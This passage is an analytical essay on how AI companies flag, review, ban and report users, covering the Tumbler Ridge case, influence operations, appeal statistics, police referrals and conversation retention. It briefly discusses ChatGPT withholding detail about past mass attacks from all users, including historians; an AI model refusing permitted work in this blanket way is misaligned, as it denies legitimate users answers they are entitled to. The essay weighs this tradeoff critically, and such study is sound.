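Outsiders have even less information. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company did give the police details of a second account the shooter had used. But without the conversations, the province can't assess whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision in June 2025.

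Investigators do sometimes confirm that a flag was right. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website with copied and misattributed academic work, an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia, and attempts to hide the Russian origins of the people running the campaign. The company banned the accounts and judged that the campaign had reached fairly small audiences. Operators normally lack such outcome data, which covers both what the users were doing elsewhere and how much difference it made.

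A user's own requests can also provide the confirmation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (February 2026) reported that ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider network of covert operations, which is hard to explain innocently.

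For some material, nobody needs to work out the user's aim. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation reports, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from software that compares uploaded files with known abuse material. Only 193 were in the category that includes grooming, trafficking and imminent risk to a child, where a reviewer is more likely to need to interpret what someone meant.

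These confirmed cases are not a representative sample of flags. An influence campaign has to publish material that investigators can find, whereas one person planning violence may leave no public trace before acting. Investigators also tend to start from accounts somebody has already noticed, so they learn much more about correct flags than about misses.

An operator could get better data by asking the police what happened after each referral, and by having a second team re-examine a random sample of the cases its reviewers dismissed. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 on its safeguards and how well they work, but Rijo notes that the company has not listed the measures the report will include. Even a count of how many referrals led to charges, no action or no reply would be more informative than the total number of referrals.

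### Attackers who can go elsewhere

Students share tricks for gaming a tutor, but they normally have to use the one their school has chosen. Organised attackers can switch to another system. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a rise since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, and illegal resellers sell access to a company's model without the company's permission.

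If attackers move to open models, an operator may record less misuse even though the total has not fallen. A classroom observer can still spot gaming that a tutor's log no longer shows, but the operator cannot observe what an attacker does with a private copy of an open model.

The flags that remain may also become less accurate. Suppose a detector flags 900 attacks and 10,000 innocent conversations a month, so 8% of its flags are correct. If half the attackers leave, it flags 450 attacks and still about 10,000 innocent conversations, and the share of correct flags drops to 4%.

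Resold access also undermines any adjustment for the kind of work a user does, because the adjustment assumes that one person produced all the activity on an account. A resold account may contain requests from dozens of customers, most of whom might be harmless, and the account's average would not describe any of them.

An organised group can also divide work among several accounts, so a detector that judges each account separately may miss the group. In the Russian case, OpenAI banned a whole cluster of accounts. Looking at groups of accounts makes sense against such opponents, but it creates a kind of false alarm that a gaming detector judging one student at a time can't produce, in which an innocent user is linked by mistake to somebody else's activity.

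Operators also have to keep more secret than teachers do. A school can tell students which behaviour counts as gaming, and everyone benefits if they stop. An operator that was equally open about what it flags would also help attackers.

However, an assistant's detector doesn't have to stop every attack by itself. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers' current software is also easy for defenders to notice, though the agency warned that this might change. Many people who intend harm are not organised attackers. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, used ChatGPT, and OpenAI's existing system flagged her.

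### Correcting a mistake about a person

A teacher who sees a row of wrong answers may know that the student has just come back from two weeks of illness, but the people who review flags at an AI company can see only the user's account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff examine a flagged conversation, the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. This is much better than letting software decide alone, but a reviewer still doesn't know the user's circumstances, such as whether they write thrillers for a living.

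An operator can avoid judging the user by restricting an answer for everyone. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the limits apply "regardless of a user’s age or reason for asking". A historian will get the same restricted answer as someone who admires the attacker. This avoids accusing the historian, but like a delay before every hint, it burdens everyone who was using the system properly.

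When the operator does have to know something about the user, proving it can be intrusive. OpenAI also estimates from users' behaviour whether they are under 18, and gives those it believes are minors a more restricted version. An adult it has misjudged can confirm their age, but only by giving personal information to Persona, an outside company they may never have heard of.

Bans are more serious, and both OpenAI and Anthropic allow appeals. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. Many can still export their data. Anthropic's published totals are among the few figures that provide any evidence about mistaken bans. The table combines its 2026 figures with those in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and late-2025 figures that No AI Lockout, a campaign for better appeals, copied from Anthropic's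 website.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 0.4% of the total. This is clear evidence that wrongful bans happen, but the true rate is probably higher, because only 3.5% of banned users appealed, and some innocent users must have given up or opened an account with a competitor. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably far too high, because innocent users have more reason to appeal.

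We also can't tell from the figures how well Anthropic detects harmful intent, because they include bans for breaking the terms of service and for using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it. The rise in successful appeals from 3% to 11% could mean the company made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. Separate totals for each type of violation would help.

Individual stories need checking too. A widely shared post on X showed a message saying that Claude had banned a user and reported them to the authorities. BleepingComputer reported that Anthropic denied banning the user and said the message wasn't real.

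An appeal can restore a user's account, but a report to law enforcement can lead to an arrest, which an appeal to the company can't undo. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo who, over two months, allegedly discussed with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

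His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. That would matter, because the replies can change what a message means. "He waits until they are asleep" is alarming on its own, but much less so if the assistant had just asked how the next chapter of a novel should begin. This case may have no such innocent explanation, and a threat to a child is a strong reason to act quickly. But whoever decides whether the man is dangerous should be able to read both sides of the conversation.

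This case is therefore not yet evidence of a correct referral or a wrongful one. OpenAI linked to a news report about it to support its claim that referrals were disrupting violent plots. But 54 days before 13 August is 20 June, so the referral must have come before the July–September period the company was reporting on.

Public pressure probably pushes companies towards reporting more people. A missed warning before a school shooting leads to a lawsuit and international news coverage. Someone who gets an embarrassing police visit over a misunderstood chat has good reasons not to talk about it, and may not know that an AI company reported them. A company that learns mainly from its public failures will therefore hear much more about missed warnings than about false alarms.

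### Keeping records of conversations

A tutor's log mostly contains answers to mathematics problems, while a person's conversations with an assistant may reveal details about their health, their marriage or their anger at their boss. Keeping these conversations longer could help an operator recognise danger, but it also creates a record that many people would never want anyone else to read.

The main argument for keeping histories is that a harmful aim may appear only across several conversations. OpenAI makes this argument in its April 2026 policy and has started to use recent chats to decide how to answer. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused if the user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. A history can also make a user look less suspicious, for example when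 someone who asks about poisons has spent six months discussing the plot of a detective novel.

Many users object to this kind of monitoring. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations for threats and might pass some to the police, the reaction was furious, Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism. Anger doesn't show that the policy is wrong. A more serious worry is that people with violent thoughts may stop talking about them to an assistant that could have calmed them down or directed them to help. This is plausible but would be hard to measure, because there is no record of the conversations people avoid.

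Records kept for safety can also serve other purposes. Under OpenAI's policy (OpenAI, 2025), the company gives governments user data in response to a valid legal demand, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Chats the company has stored to protect the public could therefore appear in an unrelated court case. Longer histories also contain more innocent messages that a detector could misclassify.

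Tumbler Ridge is a weaker argument than it may seem for keeping everyone's conversations for longer, because OpenAI had already found the shooter's first account and read enough to ban it. The company had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public. A record of the ban and the reason for it would have been more useful for recognising her than the full chats of millions of other people.

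That suggests keeping ordinary conversations for a short time and records of serious, human-reviewed cases for longer. Anthropic's 30-day limit for traffic on its most capable models would allow a search for attacks spread over several weeks. It would not cover the eight months between the ban and the shooting, but a short note about the reviewers' decision could. Such notes would need to expire, and users would need a way to challenge them, because a mistaken note would make every later flag on that person look more convincing.
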